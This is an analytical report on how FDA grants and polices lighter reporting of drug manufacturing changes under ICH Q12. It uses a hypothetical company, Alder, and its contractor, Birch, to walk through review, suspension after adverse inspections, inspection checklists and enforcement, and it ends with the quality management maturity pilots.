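FDA does not explain why it links bad data to one part of the request and poor change management to the other, but the distinction makes sense. Alder uses studies to choose its established conditions, and if Birch's data are unreliable, nobody can be sure which settings matter. Poor change management does not make the studies less reliable, but it does make it risky to let Birch put a change into use before FDA has seen the evidence.

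If Alder's science is sound but Birch often ignores its change procedures, FDA asks Alder to return to the CBE-30 route. Alder may keep its list of established conditions, but if Alder refuses to change the reporting category, FDA may treat that as a deficiency in the application. If Birch responds to the criticism during the review, the team changes its scientific judgement only if the underlying facts have changed, for example because Birch has produced data from batches that it had not disclosed.

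FDA's questioning can be demanding. According to Eglovitch, AstraZeneca's Frank Montgomery said his company's pilot application involved three rounds of questions and a teleconference, with "a lot of focus" on the PQS. This was one company's experience, from before the current procedure existed.

### What happens when FDA is unsure

Suppose that FDA last inspected Birch four years ago and the inspectors spent little time on change management. The assessor finds nothing bad in the report and not much good either. The procedure covers this situation with two rules:

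- Uncertainty about a factory's PQS should not by itself limit flexibility that the science supports.
- FDA does not start a preapproval inspection solely to settle that uncertainty, or solely because a company has proposed its own conditions or categories.

Under these rules, Alder should get what it asked for. FDA can still inspect Birch for its usual reasons. If it does, the reviewers tell the inspectors about the proposal, and the inspectors check whether the development studies at the site are trustworthy and whether Birch can manage changes. The reviewers can also recommend an inspection after approval if they still have concerns, but Alder may already be using lighter reporting by then.

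Alder must therefore show that its science is good enough, while Birch's quality system passes review unless FDA finds a reason to distrust it. This screens out factories with known problems but does not require any factory to show that its quality system is mature.

The procedure has no step at which an excellent PQS earns more flexibility than an adequate one, though some of its wording suggests otherwise. It tells reviewers that the factory "should have an effective PQS", and the assessor has to advise whether the PQS is likely to handle the proposed arrangement. It also refers assessors to a list of signs of an advanced quality system, but a factory doesn't have to show any of them. The procedure sets no minimum amount of evidence and doesn't use FDA's QMM scores. Mahesh Ramanadham, an FDA official, told companies in his slides *ICH Q12: What Industry Needs to Know* that the benefits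 increase with stronger science, risk management and quality systems. The procedure does allow more flexibility for stronger science.

As a hypothetical example, suppose 20 of 100 factories manage changes badly and FDA's records reveal the trouble at ten of those 20. Excluding those ten leaves 90 factories, ten of them bad, so the share of bad ones falls from 20 per cent to 11. If FDA instead required positive evidence of good change management, and had enough of it for only half of the 80 good factories, it would exclude every bad factory but also deny the relief to 40 good ones.

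FDA has decent reasons for this choice. A gap in the records often results from the agency's inspection schedule, not from anything the factory did. Inspecting every site with a gap would also use up the time that lighter reporting is supposed to save, and ICH Q12 rules out requiring a special inspection as a condition. However, a clean record means most when FDA has examined the factory recently and thoroughly, since a factory can have a clean record only because inspectors have hardly looked at it.

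For a change like Alder's this probably doesn't matter much, because the studies show that 30 minutes is safe no matter who runs the blender. The rule on uncertainty is harder to defend when safety depends on the factory's staff noticing something unexpected after the change. FDA could require stronger scientific evidence in such cases, but that evidence wouldn't show whether the staff are attentive.

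FDA's draft guidance proposed a more demanding approach for factories that join later. If Alder added a second contractor, it should not assume that the conditions approved for Birch would apply there, but should reassess them and justify any differences. It could also offer evidence that the new factory deserves the same flexibility. FDA would consider whether both factories work under the same PQS, what regulators have found at the new one, and how closely it follows ICH Q10, especially on managing changes. The company would have to make a positive case, whereas under the milder MAPP, reviewers should consider any concerns that the Office of Quality Surveillance raises about the new factory.

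### Using the approved categories

Suppose FDA approves Alder's request and Birch later decides to blend for 28 minutes. Birch assesses the change in its own quality system and tells Alder. The companies can start selling the tablets without the 30-day wait. Alder describes the change in its next annual report and submits an updated PLCM document with it.

Changing the agreement itself is harder. Alder could use a CBE-0 supplement to add an established condition that gives more assurance of quality, provided it kept the ordinary reporting category for that condition. Nearly any other revision, such as dropping a condition, needs a prior approval supplement, unless FDA has already agreed to it in a protocol or as part of a commitment.

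The draft guidance also asks companies to send FDA copies of test methods that they have changed without reporting the change. Companies would include the copies in the annual report for information only, and FDA would not usually review them. FDA could still notice that a change the company had treated as unreportable had altered an established condition.

### Losing the relief after a bad inspection

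Every approval letter for these arrangements makes the applicant responsible for monitoring its factories' compliance. Suppose that two years after the approval, inspectors find that Birch's operators have been altering equipment settings without telling the staff who manage changes, and FDA classifies the site as OAI. The following procedure then applies.

1. Once the initial classification is OAI, FDA staff consider whether the findings affect Birch's ability to manage changes. The compliance office does this after a routine inspection, and the manufacturing reviewers do it after a postapproval inspection.
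2. When the classification is final, the same office places an alert against Birch's identification number in FDA's system.
3. Project managers match the alert to applications that carry a marker for established conditions. This should find Alder's tablet and any other drug with such an arrangement at Birch.
4. FDA writes to Birch about its concerns. It asks Birch to inform the companies whose drugs it makes, and says that changes must follow the ordinary rules for now, even where a PLCM document allows something lighter.
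5. If a company files a supplement under the lighter category anyway, FDA corrects it. For a new drug or a biologic, the agency moves the supplement to the right category itself. A generic company may have to submit it again.
6. After Birch has fixed the problems and FDA has found it in compliance with CGMP, the agency writes to say so and Birch again informs its customers. Once FDA has also removed the alert, the approved categories apply as before.

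During the suspension, Alder would need a CBE-30 supplement to go from 28 minutes to 30. The earlier increase to 28 stands, since the procedure includes no instruction for staff to re-examine changes companies have already made by the lighter route. But FDA may ask Alder for a supplement that modifies the established conditions.

Alder does not have to prove its science again to get the relief back. Birch has to comply with CGMP and convince FDA that it has fixed how it handles changes, but it does not have to show that its system is better than average. The episode would still count against Birch in new requests, because reviewers look for a move from OAI to VAI in the past five years.

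Two parts of this process look weak. FDA compiles a list of affected applications, but the procedure has no step for writing to each applicant when the trouble starts. Alder would find out from Birch, from the public database, or when FDA corrected one of Alder's supplements, and Birch has a commercial reason to delay telling Alder.

The other weakness is that FDA describes no correction for changes reported only in annual reports. It intends to ensure that companies use the ordinary categories during an OAI classification, but it describes a correction only for supplements. The check therefore works least well for companies that have received the most relief. Suppose Alder missed the news and raised the limit to 30 minutes, planning to mention it in the annual report. FDA would have no supplement to reclassify, and the tablets could be on sale for months before anyone at the agency read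 about the change.

### Whether every OAI classification suspends the relief

FDA's template letters differ slightly on when an OAI classification suspends flexible reporting. Under the approval letter, suspension is automatic. If a factory using the established conditions becomes OAI, the applicant should report changes connected with that factory's operations under the ordinary rules, whatever the inspectors found. In the letter to the factory, staff include the suspension warning only if the site is both OAI and FDA has concerns about its ability to manage changes.

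In the original example, both letters lead to the same result because Birch's failure was in change management. But suppose the inspectors had found serious contamination in Birch's water system and no fault in how it handled changes. Under its approval letter, Alder would have to stop using the annual report route. Birch would receive no warning about its handling of changes, so it would have none to pass on.

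It would also be unclear when the suspension ended. According to the approval letter, the ordinary rules apply until FDA tells the factory that "these concerns" are resolved. The template for that message refers to deficiencies in managing changes that FDA raised earlier. If FDA never raised any, the template does not fit, and Alder might have to rely on the new inspection classification or ask FDA.

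The rest of the procedure supports both readings. FDA tells staff to make sure that changes follow the ordinary rules "while the facility is OAI", with no further condition. But in its standard message to a company that used the wrong category, FDA mentions both the factory's status and its own concerns about changes. In the draft guidance, FDA says only that findings about the PQS, particularly change management, *may* make it necessary to modify the arrangement.

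Alder would be wise to treat the suspension as automatic, because the approval letter is addressed to Alder and sets the terms of Alder's approval. An automatic suspension is also easier to verify, because anyone can look up an OAI classification, whereas FDA's opinion of a factory's change management may be known only to the agency and the factory. The conditional version fits the purpose of the relief better, since contaminated water doesn't show that a site handles changes badly. Still, a factory with one serious failure may well have others, and caution would mean a 30-day wait for Alder. FDA could remove the ambiguity by using the same condition in both letters.

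### How many companies have used these tools

FDA accepted only ten requests to join the pilot it announced in 2019. By July 2021, it had approved six of the applications, two were pending, and companies had not yet submitted the other two, Eglovitch reported.

Ramanadham gave fuller figures, which combine the pilot with ordinary use from 2021 to September 2023:

| Type of application | New applications | Supplements | Approved |
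|---|---|---|---|
| Biologics | 4 | 14 | 8 |
| New drugs | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Generics | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 6 | 19 | 14 |

FDA received 25 submissions in all, compared with more than 5,000 quality-related supplements a year. The comparison is a little unfair because one approved arrangement can cover many later changes. Almost three quarters of the submissions were for biologics, and none came from generic companies.

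FDA had not refused any application because of Q12 by then, but this overstates its leniency because some companies withdrew their proposals instead of giving the clarifications FDA wanted. The figures don't show how many did so, or whether doubts about a factory's PQS ever contributed. They also stop more than a year before MAPP 5018.3 took effect, so they cannot show how the current rules on uncertainty work.

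Most companies that used Q12 in their applications won reduced oversight of future changes, according to Pink Sheet's *How Firms Are Using ICH Q12 Guideline To Reduce US FDA Oversight*. Sandoz, for example, cut the established conditions in one biologic application by 19 per cent. Some arrangements FDA approved only shortened the list of conditions and kept the ordinary reporting categories for those that remained.

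An industry survey described by ISPE, a professional society for pharmaceutical engineers, also found that companies were slow to adopt established conditions, though many used comparability protocols. A protocol may be easier to justify because the company only has to think through a change it already expects to make. To propose its own established conditions, the company has to explain which process details matter and which do not. Downey told the 2021 meeting that in almost ten years at FDA he had seen companies put less and less detail in their applications, probably because they feared that anything they included would be burdensome to change later.

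## How inspectors check changes made without prior approval

In the invented example from the last section, Alder Pharma raises the blend time for its tablet to 28 minutes and describes the change in its next annual report. Nobody at FDA judges the change before patients take the tablets. An FDA reviewer may later spot a problem in the annual report, or an inspector may ask for the file at Birch Manufacturing, the contractor that runs the blender. If the companies decide not to report a change at all, FDA can usually find out about it only through an inspection.

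### What an inspector looks for in a change file

PIC/S, the association of national inspectorates, has written a checklist for inspecting changes made without prior approval. *How to Evaluate and Demonstrate the Effectiveness of a Pharmaceutical Quality System* (PI 054-1, 2021) covers factories that make finished medicines or active ingredients. It is a recommendation and adds no new GMP requirement. In *Entry into Force of PI 054-1 PQS Recommendation* (2021), PIC/S also offered it to industry as a "ready-made solution" to the ICH Q12 requirement for an effective pharmaceutical quality system. The checklist covers largely the same points as Q12's description of good change management, in more detail, and follows a change through four stages.

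PIC/S describes only good practice, so the failures below are invented. Birch wants to blend for longer because a new grade of filler mixes less evenly. At the same time, it is switching to a cheaper lubricant with finer particles. Alder's studies, which used the old lubricant, found that it slowed tablet dissolution only after 35 minutes of blending.

#### Proposal

The inspector starts with the change request. Birch should have recorded what prompted the change, its scope, the expected benefit and the supporting evidence, such as a run of batches in which the drug was less evenly spread. Birch should also have considered which other products, processes and sites the change could affect, and whether it affects an approved application or a promise to a regulator. PIC/S wants outside parties, such as the contractor's customer, to take part where relevant, so the inspector would look for a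 sign that Alder saw the proposal.

PIC/S also expects a factory to manage the combined risk of changes that are under way at the same time. Birch might have separate, well-kept files for the blend time and the lubricant, and staff might have judged each change harmless. If neither file mentions the other, nobody has checked whether 28 minutes is still safe with the finer lubricant.

The factory should also record the proposals it rejects. It should justify each refusal, especially if the change would have reduced a hazard, and manage the remaining risk. An inspector who read only the completed changes would not learn, for example, that managers had refused operators' requests for a new blender seal three times without giving a reason.

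#### Assessment

Factories often sort changes into classes such as critical, major and minor. For a simple, low-risk change, PIC/S accepts a short note of what the change could affect. A complex or significant change needs a formal assessment of what might go wrong, based on current knowledge of the product and process. At a minimum, a change should maintain or improve quality or patient safety without making the process more variable.

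The inspector asks for the assessment of the change and the reasons for its class. Because the class determines how much work follows, a factory in a hurry has a reason to choose a lower class. The inspector might notice that Birch classed nearly every change as minor in a year when production was behind schedule, or that staff had copied an assessment from another product and left that product's name in it.

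Birch's failure to use current knowledge in its blending file would be harder to see. Staff cite Alder's studies accurately and conclude that 28 minutes is well inside the safe range, but those studies predate the new lubricant.

#### Planning and implementation

Inspectors can learn a lot by comparing dates. PIC/S expects staff to decide in advance what data they need and which results would count as success. If a company set its dissolution limit the day after the results came back, meeting that limit proves little. The file should also contain a documented approval to go ahead, and batch records will show whether operators started before they had it.

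The factory should also think about the risks of waiting. Until the longer blend begins, Birch is still making tablets with a filler that mixes poorly, so it might take extra samples from each batch. PIC/S calls such short-term measures interim controls.

The change system should also prompt staff to update regulatory filings where necessary and to tell the company that holds the approval. Birch would fail this check if someone there ticked "no regulatory impact" without asking Alder, or sent the notice to an employee who had left Alder a year earlier.

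#### Review and effectiveness

Before closing the file, Birch should show that the change achieved its purpose and met the criteria set in advance, using numerical data where possible. Staff should assess the remaining risks and monitor any unintended effects for a period set in advance. They then update the procedures and risk assessments, and routine monitoring continues.

Staff would clearly be wrong to close the file on the day the change took effect, before Birch had made enough batches to judge it. Birch could also make the mistake of checking only that the drug is now evenly spread, which was the purpose of the change, and not checking dissolution. The tablets might still pass every test but dissolve more slowly than before, leaving less margin if something else goes wrong.

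### Good files and bad decisions

PIC/S concludes that following its guidance "should provide sufficient evidence" of an effective system for managing changes, which seems optimistic. Most of the checklist covers whether staff assessed, justified or documented something, which an inspector can establish from the file. Judging whether they reached the right answer is harder and may require a specialist in that process. PIC/S also sets no pass mark, so two inspectors could read the same files and disagree about whether the system is effective.

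A checklist like this one is much better at exposing carelessness than at exposing risks that nobody yet understands. In the case of the valsartan recall, neither regulators nor industry understood at the time how the impurity could form, so an inspector could have read the file and found nothing wrong even if the manufacturer had completed every item.

### FDA's instructions for preapproval inspections

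FDA gives its inspectors written instructions, called compliance programmes, for each type of inspection. Four of them bear on how factories manage changes:

| Programme | Where and when inspectors use it | Issued or revised |
|---|---|---|
| 7346.832 | Factories named in pending applications for new and generic drugs | June 2026 |
| 7346.832M | The equivalent for biologics | April 2026 |
| 7356.002 | Routine and for-cause inspections of drug factories | October 2022 |
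| 7356.002F | Routine and for-cause inspections of active-ingredient factories | August 2025 |

FDA also has a separate programme, 7356.843, for inspections after approval.

The preapproval programme, 7346.832, directly addresses how companies choose a reporting category. Inspectors have used the current version since 10 August 2026. The inspector is helping FDA decide on an application for a product that is usually not yet on sale, so past changes to the factory's other products are the best available evidence of how it will treat changes to the new one.

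FDA sets four objectives: that the factory is ready for commercial production, that its methods match the application, that its data are reliable, and that the company is committed to quality in development. The first objective has five parts, two of which deal with how the factory manages changes.

Under Objective 1a, which applies to every preapproval inspection, inspectors review changes related to the product or its manufacture and confirm that data show the changes worked. They also check that staff recorded their reasons, considered risks such as hazardous impurities, and asked whether the process needed further validation (evidence that it works reliably).

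Objective 1d covers the site's procedures for managing changes. Where appropriate, inspectors audit whether the site follows those procedures for drugs already on the market. They also look into two matters that bear directly on lighter reporting:

- **Established conditions.** Inspectors verify that the change system assesses whether the company needs a new or revised established condition. Birch's trouble with the filler is a good example. If the filler's particle size turns out to affect mixing, and nobody has listed particle size as an established condition, the system should make someone ask whether to add it.
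- **Reporting categories.** Inspectors make sure that the site has procedures for working out the right category for a new or revised condition, based on the application or FDA's guidance.

These checks can apply to any company with an approved drug, even one that has never proposed its own established conditions.

A contractor like Birch may have only a brief procedure, because it can't file a supplement and Alder makes the final choice of category. The procedure may only require Birch to tell Alder about certain changes within a certain time. That could be adequate, but the reasoning behind the choice of category may be in an office that nobody is inspecting.

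#### When inspectors can skip Objective 1d

Inspectors do not have to cover Objective 1d on every visit. FDA tells them to consider risk factors, such as when no inspector has covered these matters at the site before, the quality system has changed since the last inspection, or earlier information revealed deficiencies.

The examples don't include a company's request for lighter reporting. Elsewhere in the same programme, FDA says that evaluating change management is an important part of assessing applications, particularly those that propose established conditions. Under the procedure in the last section, reviewers also tell inspectors about such a proposal, which should make inspectors more likely to cover the objective. But if inspectors approved of Birch's procedures six years ago and nothing has visibly changed, a new team could finish its inspection without asking how Birch decides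 what to tell Alder.

Reviewers decide for each application whether they need an inspection, and they can sometimes rely instead on a foreign regulator's report, records from the factory or a remote evaluation. An inspector therefore examines the choice of reporting category only if FDA decides to inspect and the team then decides to cover Objective 1d.

The fourth objective, commitment to quality in development, partly addresses staff turnover. Inspectors cover it on the first preapproval inspection, periodically afterwards, and after major changes to the quality system, management team or corporate structure. They might find that a merger had left Birch without the people who understood its blender. However, a preapproval inspection takes place only when there is an application to decide on, so this check would not happen if Birch's customers submitted nothing new after the merger.

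### Routine inspections

For a drug already on sale, routine surveillance is probably the more important check. An earlier edition of FDA's programme 7356.002, *Drug Manufacturing Inspections* (2017), divided a factory's work into six systems: quality, facilities and equipment, materials, production, packaging and labelling, and laboratory control. Change control belongs to the quality system, the only one that every inspection had to cover. A full inspection normally covered at least four systems and an abbreviated one at least two.

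Under those rules, a routine inspector always had a reason to open some change files. But FDA acknowledged that auditing every aspect of CGMP on every visit was not practical, and told inspectors to select specific examples. An inspector could cover Birch's quality system properly by looking at failed batches, complaints and a handful of changes, without reviewing any change that Alder reported by a lighter route.

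FDA revised the programme in October 2022 to cover practices that go beyond the legal minimum. According to the law firm Covington's *FDA Introduces Focus on Quality Maturity Metrics in Preapproval and Surveillance Inspections* (2022), inspectors can now record "mature quality practices", and an attachment lists examples that indicate an advanced quality system. FDA uses these observations to support its decisions, including those to make its oversight more flexible.

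Inspectors' notes on good practice could fill a gap in FDA's records. Inspectors mostly write down faults, so a factory that manages changes very well and one that manages them adequately may both get short, clean reports. A note that Birch had caught a drift in tablet hardness months before any batch failed, for example, would help an assessor who later has to judge its quality system. But the revised programme allows such notes without requiring them, and an inspector short of time will reasonably deal with violations first.

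Covington also reported an industry worry that inspectors might treat a lack of maturity as a fault and list it on a Form 483. FDA describes mature quality practices as exceeding CGMP, so their absence should not count as a violation. In practice, violations may be hard to identify, because "Birch does not review trends across its changes" could describe a factory that meets only the minimum or one whose quality unit is failing at its job.

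### Ingredient factories, biologics and postapproval inspections

The impurity in valsartan came from the active ingredient, and FDA inspects makers of active ingredients under a separate programme. Inspectors have used the current version, *Active Pharmaceutical Ingredient Process Inspection* (2025), since 2 September 2025. FDA revised it to add elements of ICH Q10, ICH Q12 and the ICH guideline on managing quality risks, along with the control of hazardous impurities. FDA wants ingredient makers to apply change management throughout their operations and to use their knowledge of the process when they judge its risks.

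Inspectors of ingredient factories have less detailed law to rely on. FDA has never published CGMP regulations for active ingredients, so the legal duty comes from the general words of the statute. Inspectors use an ICH guideline, Q7. A factory that follows Q7 will generally comply with the statute, but it may also comply in another way. If an inspector thinks an ingredient maker assessed a new solvent badly, they will argue over whether the factory met its general duty under the statute.

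Under the ingredient programme, inspectors also record reporting violations separately from manufacturing faults. If they learn that a company has failed to submit a supplement, they describe this under its own caption in the inspection report and log it under a separate code.

For biologics, FDA's *Prelicense and Preapproval Inspections of CDER-Regulated Biological Product Manufacturers* (2026) adds that a team discovering missing supplements should promptly notify both the Office of Compliance and the Office of Quality Surveillance. The second office also assesses the quality system when a company asks for lighter reporting, so the notice should reach the people who most need it. The instruction is useful because most early submissions that used the Q12 tools were for biologics.

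Postapproval inspections would be a natural time to examine the first changes a company makes under a new agreement. FDA already uses them to finish preapproval work. For instance, if a preapproval team cannot fully cover the evidence that a process works reliably, FDA tells inspectors to cover it at the next surveillance or postapproval inspection. But FDA doesn't require a postapproval inspection before a company starts using its lighter reporting categories.

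### Finding a change that the company reported wrongly

An inspector cannot tell from Birch's files alone whether Alder reported a change correctly. That takes three sets of records: Birch's log of changes, Alder's PLCM document and the reports that Alder sent to FDA. Suppose that an inspector has all three and finds these changes:

| Change in Birch's log | Category in the PLCM document | What Alder did |
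|---|---|---|
| Blend time raised from 25 to 28 minutes | Annual report | Described it in the annual report |
| Batch size raised from 200 kg to 2,500 kg | CBE-0, because the increase is more than tenfold | Described it in the annual report |
| V-blender replaced by a machine that mixes on a different principle | Prior approval supplement | Nothing |

Alder reported the first change correctly. The inspector might still object to how Birch assessed it, given the new lubricant, but a poor assessment is a fault in the quality system, not in the reporting.

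#### The batch size

Alder chose the wrong category for the second change. An FDA reviewer could discover this without an inspection by comparing the new batch size in the annual report with the tenfold limit in the PLCM document. With a CBE-0 supplement, however, FDA would have received the data before the first large batch went on sale. By the time it receives the annual report, patients may have been taking tablets from the larger batches for most of a year.

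A reviewer's options depend on how the company reported the change. If a company wrongly sends a CBE supplement for a change that needs prior approval, FDA can use its usual powers over those supplements to block or stop sales. FDA does not decide whether to approve an annual report, so for the batch size change it would have to use its general powers. It could ask Alder for the missing supplement or send an inspector to Birch. Under section 704(a)(4) of the main US drug law, it can also demand records from a factory without visiting. That would suit this case well, because a reviewer could request the test results that show whether the larger batches were evenly mixed.

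If the answers revealed significant violations, FDA could send a warning letter. FDA's *Office of Compliance 2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes these letters as a principal tool for getting companies to comply voluntarily. A letter is not a final agency action, but a company that fails to fix the violations promptly may face enforcement.

#### The blender

Alder never mentioned the third change in its reports, so no reviewer could find it by reading them. An inspector might notice the new machine on the factory floor or in the equipment records, and the next step would be to find out who was responsible for the failure.

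If Birch told Alder about the machine, as their contract required, and Alder failed to file the supplement, then Alder broke the reporting rules. Birch may have done nothing wrong, even though the inspection is at its factory. If Birch instead treated the machine as a like-for-like replacement and told nobody, that is a failure of change management, which falls under CGMP. It could contribute to an OAI classification, which would suspend lighter reporting for the drugs Birch makes under these arrangements.

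If Alder alone is at fault, the missing supplement may have little effect on Birch's classification, because FDA classifies inspections by how well the factory complies with CGMP. The public database could then show a good result for Birch and nothing about Alder's failure to report. This is fair to Birch, but it makes the database a poor guide to whether companies report changes properly.

#### How much enforcement there is

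FDA's drug compliance office sent 314 warning letters in 2025, according to its annual report. More than 120 went to manufacturing sites for adulteration, mainly because of significant CGMP breaches, and more than 180 concerned unapproved or misbranded drugs. The office's overview does not separately count unreported or misreported changes.

Those totals therefore don't measure how well the check works. Even if FDA published the number, a low count could mean that companies report their changes honestly, or that inspectors seldom compare a factory's log with what the applicant submitted. A better measure would be the share found in the wrong category among the changes that inspectors compared with FDA's records.

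### How often inspectors come

Until 2012, FDA had to inspect US drug factories every two years but had no comparable duty for foreign ones. Congress then replaced the fixed interval with a requirement to choose both US and foreign sites according to risk.

At its fiscal 2024 rate, FDA would take almost five years to inspect every drug manufacturing site once. Its catalogue listed 4,619 sites worldwide that year, 41 per cent of them in the United States, as RAPS reported. FDA carried out 972 surveillance and for-cause inspections, 27 per cent more than the year before, according to GMP Publishing. There were also 198 inspections under agreements by which FDA relies on foreign regulators. If those were in addition to the 972, the average gap between inspections falls to about four years. Preapproval visits add some coverage, though mostly at sites with new products.

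Inspections had fallen before the recent increase. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 621 foreign and 444 domestic drug inspections in fiscal 2023, RAPS reported. The total was 36 per cent lower than in fiscal 2019. GAO's count appears broader than FDA's, since the 27 per cent rise implies only about 765 surveillance and for-cause inspections in 2023.

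FDA blamed the fall on a shortage of investigators. Its inspection staff had 25 vacancies in November 2021, 55 in fiscal 2022, 73 in 2023 and, according to partial figures, 51 in 2024. The agency also told GAO that many of its investigators were relatively inexperienced, which further limited the number of inspections. Inexperience may hinder the checking of changes as much as the vacancies do. A new investigator can see that a risk assessment is missing, but only someone who knows blending would see that an assessment relies on studies of the wrong lubricant.

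Staffing has remained a problem since then. In February 2025, GAO warned that FDA still had significant vacancies among important investigators (Pharma Manufacturing, 2025, *FDA’s inspections of foreign drug manufacturers remain challenged*). Many staff left the agency that year, and by November 2026 it had more than 1,000 open jobs across all roles, not just inspectors (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). Perrone (2026, *Cyclospora outbreak followed years of declining FDA foreign inspections*) reported that a wave of inspector departures that began during the pandemic was continuing in September.

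More encouragingly, FDA's drug compliance office sent 970 letters classifying drug factory inspections in 2025 and met its 90-day target 96 per cent of the time. An October 2024 reorganisation may make classifications more consistent by moving VAI cases from district offices to that central office, which already handled OAI cases. In August 2026, FDA's leaders also argued for overhauling how the agency runs inspections, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*.

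#### What a visit every few years can catch

Birch, an invented drug maker, makes 200 changes a year, and FDA inspects it every five years, so each inspection covers 1,000 files. The inspector has time to read a sample of 30.

| Badly handled changes among the 1,000 | Chance that the 30 files include at least one |
|---|---|
| 50 | 79 per cent |
| 10 | 26 per cent |
| 1 | 3 per cent |

The sample is fairly good at revealing a factory that habitually handles changes badly, but nearly useless for catching one dangerous change at an otherwise careful factory. Real inspectors do better than this because they pick the riskier files, though they don't recognise every mistake they read.

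Even a successful inspection catches a flawed change late. With five years between visits, inspectors see a change two and a half years after it is made, on average. Prior review can stop a flawed change before it reaches patients, whereas an inspection can only end it or prevent the next one. In the earlier formula for lighter reporting, inspections therefore do little to replace the share of flawed changes that reviewers would catch. They can help establish whether the company itself catches as large a share as it believes.

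Shorter visits would weaken the check further. Perrone reported that the Trump administration has proposed a pilot programme of one-day inspections to stretch FDA's resources. Michael Rogers, who spent nearly 35 years in inspection roles at FDA, and other officials said these were not equivalent to traditional inspections, which can take a week or more to document serious problems. In one day, an inspector might be able to see whether a factory is clean and its staff follow procedures, but would hardly have time to trace several changes from the first proposal to the last follow-up test and compare them with what another company told FDA.

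Under the two kinds of relief in ICH Q10, risk-based inspections and easier reporting of changes, the best companies would probably have fewer inspections as well as fewer reviews. Each concession is sensible by itself, but together they mean that FDA would learn the least about the factories it trusts most. If one of those factories declined, the agency might not notice for years.

Records requests could reduce that risk at little cost. FDA already uses them for enforcement, and 15 of its warning letters to drug manufacturers in 2025 followed such requests instead of inspections. Once a year, the agency could ask each factory with lighter reporting for its log of changes, compare the log with the applicant's reports and request a few complete files. This would catch Alder's mistake with the batch size, and the new blender if Birch had written it down. It wouldn't reveal a change that the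 factory had kept out of its log, which is one reason to keep sending inspectors.

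## How FDA scores the maturity of a factory's quality management

FDA's quality management maturity (QMM) programme tries to measure how far a factory exceeds the legal minimum, which inspections reveal little about. Assessors spend up to a week with a factory that has volunteered, ask how it manages quality and score it from 1 to 5.

The programme began as a response to drug shortages. In 2019 a federal task force linked 62 per cent of the drugs that went into shortage between 2013 and 2017 to manufacturing or quality problems, according to *CDER's Quality Management Maturity (QMM) Program* (2023), a white paper from FDA's Center for Drug Evaluation and Research (CDER). The task force partly blamed the market, which did not reward manufacturers for mature quality systems. Buyers could compare prices but had little way to tell a reliable factory from an unreliable one, which a rating might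 change. Quality problems and manufacturing delays still caused 42 per cent of new shortages from 2022 to 2024, according to *An Update on CDER's Quality Management Maturity Program* (Twum, 2026).

In FDA's *Quality Management Maturity for Finished Dosage Forms Pilot Program* (2020), lighter reporting of changes was a secondary aim. The agency suggested that it could regulate mature manufacturers more flexibly, but put more weight on the competitive advantage a good rating would bring.

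### The pilots of 2020 to 2022

FDA announced two pilots in October 2020, one for US factories that made finished drugs and one for foreign factories that made active ingredients. The agency ran them separately because one budget covered only domestic work and the other only foreign sites. Each pilot could take up to nine sites, and seven US sites and eight foreign ones took part.

A site could join only if FDA had classified all its inspections in the previous five years as "no action indicated" (NAI) or "voluntary action indicated" (VAI). It also had to submit data on its performance, let a contractor assess it and be able to host up to ten visitors. Because of the pandemic, the contractors had to assess sites by video instead. FDA staff watched with their cameras off, according to a committee transcript (FDA, 2022).

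FDA gave the two contractors a list of topics and let each write its own questions and scoring rubric (a description of what a factory must do to reach each level). Maguire (2022), in *CDER's Quality Management Maturity Pilots*, named the contractors and described their methods:

| | US finished-drug sites | Foreign ingredient sites |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor | Pacific Force Consulting Group | Shabas Solutions |
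| Completed | September 2021 | March 2022 |
| Questions | 24, which each site first answered about itself | 66, which assessors put to the staff |
| Areas | Leadership and governance; operations; continual improvement; stakeholder engagement and satisfaction; knowledge management; workforce engagement | Sustainability; risk management; compliance, meaning how far the site exceeded the rules; quality culture |
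| Final score | Assessors debated until they agreed | Assessors scored each answer and combined the results |

At the US sites, staff rated their own factory on each question, from level 1 ("initial") to level 5 ("optimized"). The assessors then discussed unclear answers with them and asked for documents. They considered whether the site had a sensible approach, used it throughout the factory, learned from it, connected it to other work and got results. Each level covered a range of percentages, and each assessor picked a score within one of these ranges. If the scores differed by more than 15 per cent, the assessors with outlying scores defended them in turn until the team agreed.

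Maguire showed part of a sample report that compares a site's own scores with the assessors'. Of the nine items, the assessors agreed with the site on six and scored it higher than it had scored itself on three. This site doesn't seem to have overrated itself, though one sample is weak evidence about factories in general. The site also had little reason to inflate its scores, since a high score earned no relief from FDA.

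Participants estimated that the assessment took about 100 hours of their time (Maguire, Fisher and colleagues, 2023, *Lessons from CDER's Quality Management Maturity Pilot Programs*). The effort varied a lot with the number of staff who attended the meetings. FDA charged no fee.

The contractors used different questions and methods, so a score of 4 in one pilot did not mean the same as a 4 in the other. FDA accepted this because it wanted to try more ideas, and it took what it liked from each.

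### What went wrong with the scoring

Some of the rubrics were too complicated. Maguire and colleagues warned that this could make the scores subjective, because assessors had to decide which part of a long description mattered most.

Questions also overlapped. When assessors asked about risk management, staff often described how they handled changes. When assessors later asked about change management, staff answered many questions with "As we explained earlier", Maguire told FDA's advisors in 2022. The repetition wasted time and could distort the scores, because one good answer might count twice. It also made it hard to judge separately how well a site managed changes, which is what FDA would most want to know before easing reporting.

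Some questions did not apply to every factory, and some sites could not or did not answer. Unanswered questions are hard to score fairly. If assessors leave them out of the average, a site can raise its score by refusing to discuss its weakest area. If they count them as failures, an ingredient maker may lose points on a question that applies only to tablet makers. FDA was still exploring solutions in late 2022.

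The assessors caused other problems. They sometimes lectured the staff, asked questions out of curiosity or missed the chance to follow up an answer. They also asked leading questions. Staff can just say yes to "You check every change afterwards, don't you?", but they have to give some evidence when asked, "Tell us about the last change that didn't work." The plan to spend 15 minutes on each question also failed, because some topics needed more time and others less.

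A more serious problem with working by video was that assessors could not interview operators away from their managers. An operator is unlikely to complain that the quality unit approves everything if the head of that unit is on the call. Both contractors thought private interviews were necessary to judge a factory's culture.

Maguire and colleagues concluded that assessors needed training in interviewing and in the CGMP rules. An assessor who doesn't know the rules might give a factory credit for something the law already requires.

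Most participants liked the pilots anyway. Many said that the assessment had found weaknesses that their internal audits and FDA's inspections had missed.

### The advisory committee's vote

On 2 November 2022, FDA asked an advisory committee of outside experts whether it should establish a QMM programme to encourage investment in mature quality practices. All nine voting members said yes, according to FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of Pharmaceutical Science and Clinical Pharmacology Advisory Committee Meeting* (2022). Several added that the programme would be challenging to implement.

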